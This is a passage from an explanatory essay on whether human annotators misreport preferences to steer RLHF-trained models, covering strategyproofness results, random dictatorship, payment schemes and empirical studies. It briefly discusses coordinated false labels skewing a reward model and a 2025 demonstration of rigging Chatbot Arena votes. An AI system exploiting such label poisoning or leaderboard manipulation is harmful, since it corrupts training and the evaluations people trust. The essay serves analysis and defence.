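where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve this bound. The loss of average utility is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

where κ* measures how well the data cover the best model's behaviour. Both terms shrink if the number of annotators k grows and the number of comparisons per annotator grows much faster. Doubling the annotators requires four times as many comparisons from each of them just to keep the second term constant. This is demanding, given that annotators in the chatbot dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues used made about 57 comparisons each.

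The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the average weight as more people take part. That happens if weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not if a minority cares much more than everyone else. Suppose 25% of people have a weight of 4 on humour and 75% have a weight of −0.67. The average is 0.5 but the median is −0.67, so the method removes humour even though people would gain from it on average. Recruiting more annotators doesn't help. The assumption of independent features is also doubtful, because making an answer more detailed usually makes it longer.

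### Following a randomly drawn annotator

Wojtowicz and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about ordinary pooled RLHF, which they find strategyproof when labels contain no noise. They too assume linear utilities. In their framework, the trained model chooses between two responses at a time with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the pairs in use resemble those in training. As described earlier, pooled training then has the same average effect as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. A false label makes the model more likely to choose the response the annotator likes less, and the annotator gains nothing on other questions.

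The model uses its scores differently here than in the example where two annotators made B win by claiming to prefer C to A, so the two results don't conflict. The table shows how often each response appears if the model repeatedly chooses between two of the three at random.

| Labels | A | B | C | Response with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8/15 | 7/15 | 0 | A |
| Two annotators falsely choose C over A | 6/15 | 7/15 | 2/15 | B |

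The false labels replace some of A's appearances with C, which the two annotators like least, and don't make B appear more often. But a model that always gives the highest-reward response switches from A to B, so the two annotators gain by lying. Reinforcement learning with a small penalty for drifting behaves more like this second model. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result is therefore weak reassurance about a chatbot that developers have trained hard to maximise reward.

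Noise explains why the result is compatible with the findings of Kleine Buening and colleagues. When labels are noisy, an honest annotator with a mild preference will sometimes pick the response they like less. If they pick their favourite every time instead, they appear to care more than they do and move the model further in their direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that with noisy labels, an annotator in pooled RLHF gains from overstating their preferences by any factor, and always gains more from a larger one. With noiseless labels, everyone's choices already look as strong as possible, so nobody can exaggerate. Exaggeration would be hard to detect, since an annotator who exaggerates looks the same as a careful one.

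Pooled training with noiseless labels is a random dictatorship if each annotator's share of the labels is the same for every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model's random choices can reproduce a random dictatorship on average, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to train a separate model for each person. Linear utilities also allow other strategyproof methods, such as a majority vote on each pair, because they rule out some of the preferences that Gibbard's theorem allows.

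Random dictatorship ignores strength of preference. In the earlier example, where a quarter of people strongly prefer Y to Z and the rest slightly prefer Z, Y is better on average, but a randomly drawn person picks Z 75% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure benefit as the improvement over a coin toss and show that random dictatorship can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible improvement. They also calculated how much benefit it loses on four sets of real choices.

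| Choices | Benefit lost | Average lead of the majority over the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Which chatbot response is better | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 41 points |

The losses are well below the worst case, and they are smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly disagreed about how much a feature mattered rather than whether it was good or bad. Still, losing a quarter of the possible benefit on chatbot responses is a lot. The figures also depend on the researchers' common scale, which treats equally consistent people as caring equally.

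Random dictatorship also leaves some people worse off than a coin toss would. Pooled RLHF and the model with the highest total utility do the same on the chatbot data. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore propose a variant that maximises total utility while keeping everyone's benefit above a chosen floor. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of utilities that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Raising the floor protects these people but lowers average utility, and in the chatbot data a small number of annotators accounted for most of that reduction. The researchers don't claim this variant is strategyproof, and it probably isn't, because anyone who can appear to be harmed gains influence.

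### Whether people misreport

Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing for RLHF than for elections, because RLHF involves so many possible responses and produces a scoring function instead of a single winner. An annotator who labels a tiny part of the data can hardly predict how a false label will change the model. They also cite research on classifiers in which around 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the result substantially. They suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic labeling.

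These are good reasons not to worry much about individuals, but they are less convincing for organised groups. A scoring function generalises from labelled responses to new ones, so coordinated false labels can affect answers that nobody in the group has seen. On a specialised topic with 200 annotators, only 20 people are needed to make up 10%.

Strategyproofness doesn't protect against groups either, because it considers one person's misreport at a time. With the median method, the three annotators above get a serious, detailed model, which gives them utilities of 1, 1 and −2. Annotators 1 and 3 can make a deal in which annotator 1 votes for less detail and annotator 3 votes for more humour. The model becomes funny and brief, and the utilities change to 2, −1 and −1, so both of them gain at annotator 2's expense. Recruiting participants at random makes such deals harder, and the organisers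 of some votes on written principles try to do this.

Experiments show that people change their behaviour when they know an AI system will learn from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Each study had roughly 200–300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. Participants who thought they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money. According to WashU, the change persisted after they learned their decisions no longer trained the AI.

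It is debatable whether this is misreporting. The participants' choices no longer showed what they would have accepted for themselves, but may have shown how they wanted an AI to behave. A developer who wants to learn the latter could still use them. The result is still a problem for methods that treat behaviour as a direct record of a person's own utility.

Users of recommendation systems also adapt their feedback. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 people a custom music player and varied the description of its algorithm. People told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. Behaviour also changed when people expected personal recommendations at the end. In a follow-up survey, nearly half said they behaved strategically on real platforms,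 and some said they ignored content they liked so that the platform wouldn't recommend too much of it.

These users were mostly trying to get better recommendations for themselves, which needn't harm anyone else. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns people who share a single outcome, so it doesn't explain their behaviour. A more likely cause is the algorithm's crude interpretation of a "like". But a company that trains a shared chatbot on ratings users give to improve their own results will misread what they want. Users may do this less with a chatbot than with a music service, where the effect on later recommendations is easier to notice.

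A high rank on a public leaderboard is good publicity for a model's developer, so the stakes are commercial. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) showed that false votes could raise a chosen model's position. This proof of concept shows that the ranking was vulnerable, but not how often anyone has exploited it.

Paid annotators probably care more about finishing their work than about steering a model. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who checked labels suggested by an AI system showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors, which saved them effort. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI also left more errors uncorrected. Neither pattern suggests an attempt to influence a model's values.

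### Telling strategy from other causes

A label can differ from a person's preference even when nobody intends to deceive. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recalls Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked about the same political issues months apart, because they had no settled opinion but answered anyway. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the results. People may also choose one option in a direct comparison but rate the other higher.

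*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences. Reward models learned the resulting errors without any visible change in standard performance measures. People who don't notice that their choice has been reversed are unlikely to have made it strategically.

Instructions and background information also affect the preferences people report. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video of a system's behaviour significantly shifted the preferences people expressed. The paper recommends showing annotators how the system actually behaves, which it distinguishes from manipulating them with unrepresentative examples. Annotators who follow a company's guidelines may also choose responses they personally dislike. This is not misreporting, because the company asked them to apply its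 standard rather than their own.

Checks for carelessness won't catch annotators who want to steer a model, because they can give the same false answer every time. Removing inconsistent annotators would therefore increase the strategic annotators' share of the remaining labels. A better test is to vary what people believe their answers will be used for, as Cen and colleagues did. A developer could tell a random half of the annotators that their labels will shape a model they will use, and tell the other half that their labels will only help to test one. Random errors should be about equally common in both halves unless the first half takes more care. If the first half shifts towards particular kinds of response, people are probably adjusting their answers to influence the model.

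### Paying for honest answers

Payments can remove the incentive to exaggerate. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) scheme, people pay for the loss their participation causes others. In the example at the start of this section, the other annotators' ratings favour B by 3 points. The last annotator can still make A win by exaggerating, but would then owe the equivalent of 3 points for a gain of only 7 − 5 = 2. With honest ratings, B wins and the annotator pays nothing. Rawat describes proposals to use VCG schemes when several parties' reward models shape one language model. These schemes need an exchange rate between money and utility, which raises the earlier problem that a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical and designed their method to work without them.

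Other schemes reward honest effort when nobody can check an answer against the truth. The simplest pay annotators for agreeing with each other, which can reward lying when values differ. If 70% of people prefer one response, a member of the minority who knows this has a 70% chance of matching a random colleague by lying and a 30% chance by being honest. The Bayesian truth serum reduces the incentive to lie by also asking people to predict the others' answers, and rewarding answers that are more common than predicted.

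Both kinds of reward assume that annotators care about the payment and not about what the model learns. In *Bias in the Loop*, offering bonuses to the best performers made no meaningful difference to the quality of the work. The participants who trained an AI in the ultimatum game gave up money to make it fairer, so a bonus would work on such people only if they valued it more than their influence on the model.
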